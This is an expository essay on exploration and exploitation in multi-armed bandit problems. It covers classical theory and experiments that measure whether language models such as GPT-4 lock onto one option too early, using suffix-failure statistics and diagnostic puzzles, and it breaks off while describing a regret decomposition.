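# Exploration and exploitation in language model agents: do they commit too early, and how can that be measured?

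## Bandit problems and three meanings of over-commitment

An agent that learns from its own choices has to divide them between exploration (trying options it knows little about) and exploitation (repeating what has worked). Over the past few years, researchers have tested language models in small games that isolate this trade-off, and many report that the models settle on an early success and stop exploring. Deciding whether this is an error, and what kind, requires theory that statisticians and economists developed long before language models existed.

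The standard small game is the bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards, in which the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. The options are called arms, after the lever of a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". William Thompson stated the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where a doctor must pick a treatment for each patient before anyone knows which is better, and Herbert Robbins gave it its modern form in 1952. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019), a survey of the field, repeats the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as sabotage.

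In the version that most experiments use, arm a pays 1 with a fixed probability μ(a) and 0 otherwise. One choice and its outcome make a round, a run is one complete play from an empty history, and the number of rounds in a run is its horizon, T. The gap is the difference in average reward between the best arm and the next best. Researchers score a learner by its regret, the reward it loses in expectation by not choosing the best arm every time:

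regret(T) = sum over all arms a of [μ(best) − μ(a)] × [expected number of times the learner chooses a]

Regret is calculated from the expected rewards of the arms a learner chooses, so a learner that picks the best arm in all T rounds has zero regret even if every round happens to fail. Theorists mostly care about how regret grows with T. If it grows in proportion to T, the average loss per round stays the same, but if it grows more slowly, the average loss shrinks towards zero.

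### Four rules for choosing

Here n(a) is the number of times the learner has tried arm a, and s(a) is the number of those tries that succeeded. Four rules appear throughout the literature.

- The greedy rule tries each arm once and from then on chooses the arm with the highest average, s(a)/n(a). It works when the early averages already rank the arms correctly, because it then wastes nothing on the others.
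- Epsilon-greedy picks an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise follows the greedy rule. It works because every arm keeps getting tries, so every average eventually comes right.
- UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", chooses in round t the arm with the highest s(a)/n(a) + √(2 ln t / n(a)). It works because the added bonus is large for an arm with few tries and shrinks as the tries add up, so a bad arm cannot stay on top for long.
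- Thompson sampling draws a random number for each arm from the distribution Beta(s(a) + 1, n(a) − s(a) + 1), which describes how high the arm's success rate might plausibly be given its record, and chooses the arm with the highest draw. It works because the distribution for a little-tried arm is wide, so that arm sometimes draws a high number and gets another chance.

The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) compares blind and directed exploration by their regret, which is of order T^(2/3) for epsilon-greedy but only √T for UCB. Epsilon-greedy can do much better if ε shrinks over time, but the schedule given in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) requires a lower bound on the gap, which a real learner rarely has. UCB and Thompson sampling don't need this bound, which is one reason they are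 the usual benchmarks.

### The smallest case of lock-in

Suppose two arms pay with probability 0.6 and 0.4, and the learner tries each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better arm fails and the worse one succeeds. The better arm then has an average of 0. The worse arm's average will drift down towards 0.4, but it can never reach 0 because it includes a success, so the greedy rule never tries the better arm again. This is lock-in, which means choosing one arm for the rest of a run, whether or not it is the best. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, describe this kind of opening as the classic argument for why a learner needs to explore.

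The full risk of ending on the worse arm is higher than 0.16. Both arms fail on their first try with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the greedy rule then picks at random between two averages of 0 until one arm succeeds. The worse arm succeeds first with probability 0.4, which adds 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096 and brings the total to 0.256. More than a quarter of greedy runs therefore end on the worse arm, even before counting those in which both arms start with a success and the better one later has a run of failures. Over 100 rounds, a run that goes wrong at the start uses the worse arm 99 times and loses 19.8 successes in expectation.

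The other rules all return to the better arm after the same unlucky start. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 has a 5 per cent chance per round of trying it again, so the wait is 20 rounds on average. Thompson sampling has a one-in-six chance of trying it again in the next round. UCB tries it again by round 7, even if the worse arm gives a reward every time until then.

Trying each arm a few more times at the start does not fix the greedy rule. An exercise in Slivkins's textbook, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), is to prove that after a fixed number of tries of each arm, the rule still abandons the better one for good with a probability at least proportional to the gap. A small change to the averages helps more. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study a greedy rule that scores each arm by (s(a) + α)/(n(a) + β), as if the arm had already had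 α successes in β tries. With α = β = 1, one failure leaves the better arm with a score of 1/2. The worse arm's score must eventually fall below 1/2, and the rule then returns to the better arm. After two failures the better arm's score is 1/3 and a return is no longer certain, so larger pseudo-counts are needed to make the rule slower to abandon an arm.

### Why an optimal learner can end on the wrong arm

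Suppose each of the two arms has been tried once and one round remains. Any sensible learner picks the arm that gave a reward. In 16 per cent of cases that arm is the worse one, and better reasoning could not have prevented the mistake.

Exploring becomes more worthwhile when more rounds remain, but only slowly. A learner that started with no opinion about either arm would now estimate the success rates at 1/3 and 2/3. Unless the leading arm's estimate falls in the meantime, the trailing arm would need four successes in a row to overtake it, so testing it is only worthwhile if enough rounds remain afterwards to benefit from the result. For two arms, Zhou and colleagues give the long-run loss from lock-in as T × gap × the probability of locking onto the worse arm. For the greedy rule in the example above, that is at least 0.05 × T, or about half a success over 10 rounds and about 51 over 1,000.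 Avoiding lock-in requires spending rounds on arms that look bad, and over a short horizon this can lose more than lock-in would. In their simulations, greedy rules with well-chosen pseudo-counts matched or beat Thompson sampling.

Discounting has the same effect as a short horizon. A seller who must choose among a few prices without knowing the demand for the product faces a bandit problem in which the prices are the arms. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the demand. The seller values a sale next period at only a fraction δ of a sale now, so all present and future rounds together are worth 1/(1 − δ) present rounds, or 25 when δ = 0.96. After enough bad luck with the better price, the seller expects to lose more by trying it again than the information could be worth, and rationally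 stops charging it.

Economists call this incomplete learning, and later work found it in many settings. Sometimes it happens because the chosen action gives no evidence about which hypothesis is true. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, give an example with two possible demand curves, 1.4 − 0.9p and 0.8 − 0.3p, that both predict a sale half the time at a price of 1. A seller who always charges 1 learns nothing about which curve is true, no matter how many customers arrive. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, show that a seller who can pick any price in a range, updates beliefs perfectly and values information can still stay near a wrong demand curve that is correct at the price it charges. They prove that, setting aside some exceptional cases, no strategy with a positive chance of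 learning the truth is optimal for any fixed discount factor below one.

That theorem concerns a continuous choice and a straight-line response, so it does not carry over to a choice among five buttons, where an optimal learner goes wrong only some of the time. Rothschild's result requires discounting. Jacko points out that an optimal rule of the same family, applied without discounting to an unlimited horizon, eventually identifies the best arm.

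In *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, Hudja and Woods (2025) simulated a million two-armed games of 25 rounds, a size that experiments actually use, with success rates drawn at random. The optimal player chose the better arm in 80 per cent of rounds and experimented, meaning that it chose an arm with the lower expected immediate reward, in only 3 per cent. Their human subjects experimented in 19 per cent of choices and picked the better arm in 70 per cent. I think this is the most useful comparison in the human literature for interpreting experiments on language models, because people explored about six times as much as the optimal player and still picked the wrong arm more often. A low score for finding the best arm is therefore weak evidence of too little exploration.

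Comparisons with standard bandit algorithms also need caution. In two-armed problems with a gap of 0.2, Jacko computed that standard forms of UCB had five to ten times the regret of the optimal design, because they explore far more than is useful over a limited horizon. A model that explores less than UCB might be exploring too little, or it might be closer to the optimum. Researchers can check this directly for two arms, since an ordinary laptop can compute the exact optimal policy for horizons of around 1,000 rounds in a few minutes.

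Over-commitment, then, should mean lock-in that a reasonable learner with the same information and horizon would have avoided. The horizon has to be the one that matters to whoever bears the loss. Banihashem and colleagues study a chain of agents who share one record, where each agent makes a few choices, explores optimally for its own benefit and leaves. Although no single agent makes a mistake, for any fixed number of choices per agent the chain abandons the better arm with positive probability, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

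### How a language model plays

A language model's weights do not change during a game, so whatever it learns has to come from its prompt. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) clearly describes the procedure. A first message describes the situation, such as a set of buttons that pay out at unknown rates, and states the number of rounds. A second message contains the history of choices and rewards and a reminder of how to format the answer. The model names a button, a program draws the reward and adds it to the history, and the experimenter sends the longer prompt for the next round. N runs of T rounds therefore take N × T queries, which is why these experiments are expensive and often small.

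Their main problem had five arms, one paying with probability 0.6 and four with probability 0.4, so it is the example above with three more bad arms. Around it they varied the prompt in five ways:

- buttons to press, or advertisements to show to users;
- neutral wording, or a hint about balancing exploration and exploitation;
- the raw list of past rounds, or a summary with the number of tries and the average reward of each arm;
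- a single arm as the answer, or a probability for each arm;
- the answer alone, or a chain of thought first, meaning reasoning that the model writes out before it answers.

That makes 32 prompts. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At temperature 0 the model gives essentially the same answer to the same prompt, so any exploration must come from how it responds to the history.

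### Three claims in one word

A model might try both arms, see the better one fail and the worse one succeed, and then choose the worse one 98 more times. It may have read the record correctly but chosen not to explore. It may have given the first success more weight than the many failures that followed. Or it may have taken one success as proof that the arm was a winning one. All three explanations fit the same list of choices, and papers on language models tend to call all of them over-commitment.

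Too little exploration concerns how a learner acts on its uncertainty. A model would show this if it could state the counts and averages correctly and had plenty of rounds left, but still repeated the leading arm where an optimal learner would try another. A common summary measure is the suffix failure, a run in which the model never chooses the best arm again after a given round. A sharper test offers two arms with equal averages but different numbers of tries, such as one success in two tries and three in six. The two arms look equally good for immediate reward, but choosing the less-tried one gives more information. Hudja and Woods found that people took the less-tried arm in fewer than 20 per cent of such choices when it was not the one they had just used, although they experimented a great deal elsewhere. Exploring often is a separate skill from exploring where it is informative, and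 a count of switches measures only how often a learner explores.

A learner may over-commit because it gives early outcomes too much weight when forming its estimates. When success rates are fixed, the order of past outcomes carries no information beyond the counts. An experimenter can therefore show a model two histories with identical counts, one with an arm's successes at the beginning and one with them at the end. If the model favours the arm more when its successes came first, it is giving early outcomes extra weight. Free play cannot show this, because early outcomes also affect which arms the model tries next. Under the greedy rule, for example, a first success decides the whole run by determining which arm gets further data, even though the rule weighs every outcome equally. Replacing the history with a summary of counts removes the order from the prompt, so any lock-in that persists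 needs another explanation.

Hudja and Woods ran a statistical version of this test on people, holding each arm's successes and failures constant. Their subjects overreacted to the latest outcome, which is the opposite bias. They also tended to stay with the arm they had chosen last. Staying after a success does not itself indicate bias, because the optimal player in these games never switches after one.

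The effect of an option's position in a list can be mistaken for an effect of early outcomes. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three models from 2024 picked the first-listed answer to opinion questions 77 to 79 per cent of the time, against a chance rate of about 37 per cent. If a model tries the first button first and then stays with it, the cause may be the button's position in the list. Shuffling the buttons between runs separates the effect of position from the effect of early outcomes.

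A learner who sees patterns in noise has a mistaken idea of what chance looks like. In 1971 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the ironic name "law of small numbers" to the belief that a small sample should resemble its source about as closely as a large one does. Small samples are less even than this belief implies. Twenty tosses of a fair coin contain a streak of four or more identical results about 77 per cent of the time. Someone who expects the tosses to look well mixed will want a reason for the streak. Mistaking a streak or cluster produced by chance for a real pattern is called the clustering illusion.

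The same belief can push choices in either direction. It leads a person who is sure a coin is fair to expect tails after four heads, which is the gambler's fallacy, but it leads a person who doesn't know an arm's success rate to conclude after four successes that the rate must be very high. *Mislearning from censored data* (He, 2022) shows that the gambler's fallacy can also distort estimates of an average. In its model, people learn from predecessors who stopped as soon as a draw was good enough, so the record contains bad streaks and no good ones. Because they expect luck to reverse, they underestimate how often bad draws follow one another and become too pessimistic. Expecting a streak of successes to end predicts switching arms, so only the inference from a streak to a high success rate predicts lock-in.

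The natural test for this claim is a problem in which all the arms have the same success rate, as in the hiring game, where a model assigns workers from equally able groups to different jobs. Choices alone are poor evidence there, because sticking to one arm loses no reward and a greedy rule, which involves no theory about the arms, will often do the same. The evidence has to come from the model's predictions: what success rate it gives for an arm that has succeeded four times out of five, whether it would bet on a difference between the arms, and whether its confidence drops when the prompt explains that every arm may have the same rate.

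## Locking onto one arm: how suffix failures are measured

Krishnamurthy and colleagues introduced the suffix failure as a measure in 2024, and many later bandit experiments on language models copy their set-up. The 2024 study tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a compressed 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Newer models replaced all three long ago, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The method is still in use, though, and easy to misread.

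Runs on the main five-armed problem, where the gap is 0.2, lasted 100 rounds. GPT-3.5 played 20 runs with each of the 48 combinations of the 32 prompt designs and the temperature settings. GPT-4 cost about ten times as much, so it played ten runs with each of only ten combinations. The benchmark algorithms took almost no compute to simulate, and each played 1,000 runs.

### Why total reward was too noisy

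A learner that always chooses the best arm can expect 60 successes in 100 rounds, and one that never does can expect 40. Random payouts give a single run's total a standard deviation of about 5 successes (√(100 × 0.24) ≈ 4.9). Good and bad methods differ by much less than 20 successes over 100 rounds, because a good method spends many rounds finding the best arm. The median total was about 51 successes for UCB, 49 for Thompson sampling and 48 for the greedy rule. An average over ten runs still varies by about 1.5 successes from random payouts alone, and by more when some runs end on the wrong arm, so ten runs are too few to tell these methods apart reliably.

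GPT-4's result with the basic prompt shows that reward can be misleading. This prompt describes buttons in neutral wording, lists the raw history and allows no chain of thought. The model's median total was about 53 successes, better than either benchmark algorithm, although in half of its runs it had stopped choosing the best arm.

More runs would remove the noise, but 100 rounds would still be too few to show the loss from lock-in, because that loss grows with the number of rounds. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, simulated the same rules for 500 rounds with the same gap. The greedy rule chose the best arm in 52 per cent of rounds, Thompson sampling in 74 per cent and UCB in 82 per cent. Runs of that length are expensive with a language model.

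### The statistics that replaced it

Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked for signs of long-term failure that show up in short runs. They settled on these:

- SuffFailFreq(t) is the share of runs in which the learner never chooses the best arm from round t to the end. The headline figure uses t = T/2, so here it covers the last 50 rounds or so.
- MinFrac is the share of rounds that go to the least-chosen arm, averaged over runs. Multiplying it by the number of arms, K, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly even choices.
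- GreedyFrac is the share of rounds in which the learner chooses an arm with the highest average so far.

SuffFailFreq detects lock-in on a wrong arm. A run that has locked in this way cannot recover, since it would have to choose the best arm to learn that it is best. Random choice almost never produces a suffix failure, because the chance of missing one particular arm out of five for 50 rounds is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. The statistic understates how often a learner locks in, because a run that locks onto the best arm in round 2 does not count as a suffix failure, even if the reasoning behind the choice was poor.

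The greedy rule had a SuffFailFreq of 48 per cent. Much of that comes from runs in which the best arm fails on its first pull and at least one other arm succeeds on its first, which with five arms has probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.6^4) ≈ 0.35. Thompson sampling and UCB had frequencies of 1 and 2 per cent. An optimal player that knew it had 100 rounds would probably give up on the best arm somewhat more often than that, so these frequencies are not targets. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not calculate the optimal player's frequency.

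MinFrac detects the opposite problem, a learner that never narrows its choices. Over 100 rounds, even a random chooser scores only about three quarters on the rescaled version, because by chance it picks some arms more often than others. The greedy rule scores 0.05, the score for trying the least-chosen arm exactly once. A score below 0.05 means the learner left at least one arm untried in some runs.

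GreedyFrac separates learners that choose the arm with the highest average reward so far from learners that repeat an arm for some other reason. It has no ideal value, since Thompson sampling scored 0.62 and UCB scored 0.76, and both do well.

### What GPT-4 did

The table gives results from Krishnamurthy and colleagues for the three rules and for six of GPT-4's ten combinations, all at temperature 0. They rescaled the median reward so that always choosing a worse arm gives 0 in expectation and always choosing the best arm gives 1.

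| Player | Median reward | SuffFailFreq(T/2) | K × MinFrac | GreedyFrac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Greedy rule | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4, summarised history | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary, chain of thought | 0.68 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, the same with a second reminder to reason | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 0.69 |
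| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary, chain of thought, probabilities | 0.37 | 0% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 permanently stopped choosing the best arm about as often as the greedy rule does. In many runs it almost never chose the best arm, and in most of the others it chose that arm nearly every time. An average over such runs therefore doesn't describe a typical run. A median is hardly better, because when about half the runs are at each extreme, it depends on the one or two in the middle.

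Krishnamurthy and colleagues also ran the basic prompt 20 times for 500 rounds each. More than 60 per cent of those runs ended in suffix failure, and this time the reward was clearly below that of the benchmark algorithms. This supports their claim that a suffix failure at 100 rounds predicts a lasting loss. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generally did worse than GPT-4.

The failure rates are equal, but the behaviour behind them differs. When GPT-4 saw a summary of each arm's tries and average reward, it chose the leading arm in 99 per cent of rounds, which is almost exactly greedy play. With the raw history it chose the leading arm in only 52 per cent of rounds, less often than Thompson sampling does, yet it tended to stay on a single arm for long stretches. Presumably it often kept choosing an arm after another had a higher average reward. Its K × MinFrac of 0.03 also means that it left at least one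 arm untried in at least three of the ten runs. A high SuffFailFreq is therefore compatible with greedy play, repetition and leaving arms untried, which need different explanations.

The one combination that succeeded used a hint, a summarised history and a chain of thought, and repeated the request to reason step by step at the end of each message. The hint was only that the first message called GPT-4 "a bandit algorithm in a room with 5 buttons", while the neutral version just told it that it was in the room. Without the second reminder to reason, the same prompt failed in three runs out of ten. In a longer test of 40 runs of 200 rounds each, the successful prompt failed in 3 per cent of runs. GPT-4 rarely abandoned the best arm in that test, but this did not yet bring extra reward, as its median reward was 0.54, slightly below the greedy rule's 0.60.

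Later work has found that the two measures diverge in the same way. For example, *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that agents trained on bandit problems had lower regret after training but more suffix failures over 300 rounds.

### The opposite error

Two of the prompts in the table never produced a suffix failure but still did badly. In both, GPT-4 gave a probability for each button, and a program drew the choice from those probabilities. It kept giving every button a substantial probability, so even the least-chosen one got 8 to 10 per cent of the rounds, compared with under 6 per cent for Thompson sampling. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a uniform-like failure.

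MinFrac can be high early on, since any learner has to sample widely at the start, but it should fall as evidence builds up. Over 200 rounds and 20 runs, it fell for UCB and Thompson sampling but stayed level for GPT-4 with prompts that had it answer with probabilities, and GPT-4's reward was clearly lower. These prompts would have ranked among the best on suffix failures alone.

The error also depends on wording. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced the buttons with advertisements, the same two answer formats produced suffix failures in two of three runs, and GPT-4 chose the leading advertisement in every round. Three runs is a very small sample, but a fixed tendency to explore too much or too little can't easily explain why GPT-4 spread its choices evenly with one wording and always chose the leader with the other.

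### Does a summary of the history help?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute much of the successful prompt's performance to the summary. To test this, they replaced the summary with the raw list and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Over 200 rounds, suffix failures rose from 3 to 12 per cent, or from one run in 40 to about five. This is weak evidence for an effect. Later sections discuss how much samples of 10 to 40 runs can establish.

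In their results for GPT-3.5, however, summarising the history increased suffix failures in ten of 12 pairs of prompts on the main bandit problem with buttons. The prompts in each pair differ only in whether the history is raw or summarised. With the basic prompt at temperature 0, for example, the frequency of suffix failures rose from 50 to 85 per cent, and GreedyFrac from 0.30 to 1.00.

A likely reason is that a model reading a raw list has to do the counting itself, and its mistakes make its choices erratic, so it sometimes explores a neglected arm by accident. A summary removes those mistakes, and a model that simply picks the arm with the highest average then becomes a perfect greedy learner. If so, a summary helps only a model that also considers how few tries an average is based on. GPT-4 seems to have done this only when it reasoned at length.

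Importance weighting, a different way of processing the history, also worked. It divides each outcome by the probability with which the learner chose that arm, so results from rarely chosen arms count for more. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe an experiment by Park and colleagues in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o both succeeded on the same five-armed problem with this weighting. Without it, GPT-4 spread its choices too evenly and GPT-4o had suffix failures. Either kind of processing is easy with five arms, but much harder when every decision comes with new circumstances, because there are then few repeated choices to average.

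### Choosing between two peers

A more recent paper, *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), found lock-in even when models were given nearly everything in GPT-4's successful prompt. In its experiment, a model passed each simple arithmetic question to one of two peers, A and B. The peers were simulated arms with fixed chances of answering correctly, 0.6 and 0.5 in the main condition. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 runs. The prompt included the number of tries and the success rate for each peer, an instruction to reason carefully, and a warning that a peer with few attempts might be "underexplored".

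All three models went to one of two extremes, choosing peer A in nearly all of the 50 rounds or in almost none. UCB's choices formed a single cluster towards the better peer. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but still often settled on one peer. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models commit within the first few rounds and that better models have the same problem.

The split is real, but the main condition is weak evidence of over-commitment. A difference of 0.1 in success rate is hard to detect in 50 rounds. Even a learner that gave each peer 25 questions would rank them wrongly about a quarter of the time. The greedy rule would end on the worse peer in at least 29 per cent of runs and would also produce two extremes, so a greedy benchmark alongside UCB would have been useful. The models also split when both peers had a success rate of 0.5, where sticking with one does not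 reduce expected performance.

The better evidence comes from a condition in which peer A answered correctly 10 per cent of the time and peer B 50 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B still frequently gave almost every question to A, which the greedy rule would do in only about one run in eight. Choi and colleagues attribute the model's behaviour to overreaction to early outcomes, but the prompt always named peer A first, and a preference for the first option would produce the same pattern.

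A follow-up test used Qwen2.5-7B and success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. A run counted as locked in if the model chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. The rate was 50 per cent with the ordinary prompt, 23 per cent when the prompt included the UCB formula, and zero when a calculator supplied the UCB scores and the model only had to choose. This definition is much looser than a suffix failure, and a player tossing a coin would meet it 38 per cent of the time. The runs were presumably longer than 50 rounds, because the reported regret is 20 and the maximum for 50 rounds with a gap of 0.2 is 10. The drop to zero still shows that the model could act on an exploration score once it had one.

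Choi and colleagues then replaced the simulated peers with real models. In one task, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held one passage, and only two passages were relevant to the question. The researchers reshuffled the passages for every question, so no peer stayed useful for long, but agents that picked their own peers often fixed on one anyway. After five rounds of discussion in the first phase, agents that picked their own peers answered 23 per cent of questions exactly right, compared with 27 per cent when a program picked peers at random. In another task, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions, but the alternatives were two other small models, and Qwen may simply have been the best of the three.

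### Do plain bandits still defeat current models?

Small open models still fail badly. On a problem with a gap of 0.2, 500 rounds and 20 runs, Gurjar and colleagues found suffix failures in 85 to 90 per cent of runs for Llama-3.1 8B at temperatures of 1 or below. At temperature 0, the model failed in 90 per cent of runs and chose the best arm in exactly 10 per cent of all rounds. The simplest explanation for both figures is that the model pressed one button for all 500 rounds in every run, and that button happened to be the best arm in two of the 20 runs. If a model plays this way, its choices don't depend on outcomes, so its failures don't come from giving too much weight to an early success.

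Size alone does not explain which models pass. In *TextBandit* (2025), which suppressed chain of thought, Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89 per cent of the time and the larger Qwen3-8B 38 per cent. The larger model still attempted to reason, so the answer format may have lowered its score. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), by contrast, the 8-billion-parameter models explored too little, while Qwen3-14B did about as well as Qwen3-32B.

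Larger models from 2025 handle at least some plain bandits easily. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports two-armed problems in which DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 chose the better arm in 95 to 98 per cent of rounds under the least random settings. But greedy play can produce high scores like these. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also used an easy problem, with four arms and a gap of 0.5, on which GPT-4 had no suffix failures with any of its button prompts. On that problem, the greedy rule earned a higher median reward than UCB or Thompson sampling.

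The same 2025 models looked less flexible when both arms paid equally. Gemini 2.5 chose the first arm 61 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between runs. The largest possible value with that average is 0.49, so most runs must have gone almost entirely to one arm. The standard deviation for people was 0.18. This suggests that the models scored highly on unequal arms because they committed quickly to an arm that happened to be the right one.

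There seem to be no published suffix failure rates for models released in 2026 on the five-armed problem or anything close to it. A current reasoning model could calculate UCB scores itself, so it would probably do well if the prompt made clear that the task was a bandit problem. Whether it would explore without that cue is less certain.

The closest evidence comes from *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), which gave five models a simulated laboratory search with 60 noisy measurements. Each measurement could test a new candidate or retest an old one. Opus 4.7 used 75 per cent of its measurements on retests, GPT-6.1 Sol 44 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 per cent, while two simple scripted strategies used 24 and 38 per cent. On the artificial version of the task, all five models finished with a worse candidate than either script. Giving a running summary of their readings to the three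 models that retested most, including Opus 4.7, changed the share of retests by at most five percentage points. But only the final pick counts in this task, so retests earn no reward and serve to check promising results. Retesting too often therefore means gathering too much evidence about old candidates, which is different from locking onto one arm of a bandit to collect its reward.

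## Misreading the record or failing to explore

A model that never returns to the best arm may have misjudged the outcomes it saw, or it may have judged them correctly but seen too few. Watching the model play freely rarely shows which happened, so researchers write a history into the prompt and ask the model for a single decision. If the question has one right answer given that history, a wrong answer is a reading error rather than exploration.

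Sometimes the cause is obvious without such a test. In one five-armed game in *Semantic Bandits*, where the names of the arms hinted at the wrong one, Qwen3-32B had tried an average of only 1.1 arms by the ninth turn. That was too few to identify the best arm, however carefully the model read the record.

### Histories with one right answer

Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, built a set of such tests, which they call exploitation puzzles. The simplest has five arms. One has reward probability 1/2 + Δ/2 and the other four have 1/2 − Δ/2, where Δ is the gap. A program draws a reward for every arm in each of T rounds. The prompt lists all the rewards, and the model has to name the arm with the highest average. Every arm has been tried equally often, so there is no neglected arm to favour.

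The right answer is the arm with the highest average in the history, even if it leads only by luck. Harris and Slivkins therefore measure difficulty by the empirical gap, the difference between the two highest averages in the history. If the leader has 13 successes in 20 rounds and the runner-up has 12, the empirical gap is 0.05, and the model has to tally 100 outcomes across five arms to detect it. For each history length, they drew ten histories at each of ten values of Δ between 0 and 0.5.

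GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, identified the leading arm every time, whatever the history length or empirical gap. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, and tended to do worse with longer histories and smaller empirical gaps. A perfect score on 100 histories is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 per cent, but errors that rare could hardly explain frequent lock-in.

Harris and Slivkins suggest that the older models' errors partly explain GPT-4's failures on bandits with raw histories. They can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4 also had suffix failures when the prompt gave it the averages, and random miscounting would tend to send it back to neglected arms. A reading error can cause lock-in only if it keeps favouring the same arm. To check for this, researchers would need to report which arms the models named in their wrong answers, as well as the share of answers that were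 correct.

GPT-5-mini's perfect score on the puzzles shows only that it can find the leading arm when asked. In real play, one arm may have 90 tries and another two, and nobody tells the model to calculate averages. The score doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini would find the leading arm unprompted in the middle of a game, or notice when an average is based on only two tries.

### When every decision comes with new circumstances

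In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a description of the situation (the context) before each choice, and the best arm depends on that context, so counts and averages for each arm no longer summarise the history. A website that picks an advertisement for each visitor faces this problem.

In Harris and Slivkins's numerical version, the context is a list of numbers between −1 and 1. Each arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, and the model isn't given the weights. The history lists past contexts with the rewards of all the arms, and the model has to choose an arm for a new context. Each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. When the context has two numbers, the expected rewards have a standard deviation of only about 0.5, so a single past round provides little information and the model must combine many.

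The correct answer here is the arm with the highest true expected reward, so even perfect use of the history sometimes leads to the wrong arm. Harris and Slivkins compare the models with linear regression, which estimates the weights from the history and is close to the best possible method because the rewards are linear. GPT-4 was nearly perfect with two arms, a one-number context and 50 rounds, but accuracy fell as the problems grew. With five arms, a five-number context and 1,000 rounds, GPT-4o chose correctly about 50 per cent of the time when given only the past rounds most similar to the new context, and about 60 per cent when given averages over groups of similar rounds. Guessing would score 20 per cent, and regression scored well above GPT-4o in both cases.

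Regression also did better than GPT-5.2 and all the versions of GPT-4o on a puzzle that did not suit it. In this version, the context describes a room and the arms are actions such as petting the animal or eating the food. The rewards depend on combinations. For example, using the tool earns a high reward if the tool is a key and there is a chest on the table, but a low one if there is a bear in the room. A linear formula can't fully capture such rules, and regression was right only about 70 per cent of the time.

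These results concern models that read a long list of data in a prompt. An agent that can run code could in principle fit the regression itself. On a smaller numerical puzzle, GPT-4 with Python beat GPT-5.2 without it, although the experiment took over six hours instead of under five minutes. But access to code is not always enough, since GPT-4o with Python had the lowest score on the room puzzle.

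### Suggesting options is a separate skill

Harris and Slivkins also report that models are good at exploration, but they use the word for a different task, so their finding need not contradict the bandit results. In their task, a model suggests a short list of options from an enormous set, and the UCB algorithm then chooses among them in a 1,000-round bandit. The model never decides whether to return to an option that looks bad.

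One task was to recommend films from a catalogue of 1,682 to each of 943 users whose tastes the model did not know. With ten suggestions from Mistral-7B, UCB averaged about 735 out of 1,000, compared with 672 for Qwen-2.5's suggestions and 570 for ten random films. With 19 suggestions, both models' suggestions scored between 675 and 680, while one random film from each of 19 genres scored 617. Models also did well at suggesting titles for research papers and answers to philosophical questions. The film result is more informative than the philosophical one, which compared the models' suggestions with random points in a mathematical space of meanings, most of which are nowhere near a sensible answer.

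A model's general knowledge helps it suggest good films, but doesn't help it decide whether to try button three again after two failures. The same model could easily do well at the first task and commit to one option too early in the second.

### Splitting a bad decision into two parts

Even with a fixed history, a model can choose wrongly because it estimates the chances badly, or because it estimates them well and then acts against its estimate. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured the two separately. They showed models a table of past cases, each with some yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome, and then a new case. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability of a positive outcome. In another, it decided whether to label the case positive, given the penalty for each kind of mistake.

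The expected cost of the model's decision, minus that of the best decision, is its regret. It has two parts, both calculated with the true probability:

belief loss = cost of the action that the model's stated probability implies − cost of the best action

optimisation residual = cost of the action the model chose − cost of the action that its stated probability implies

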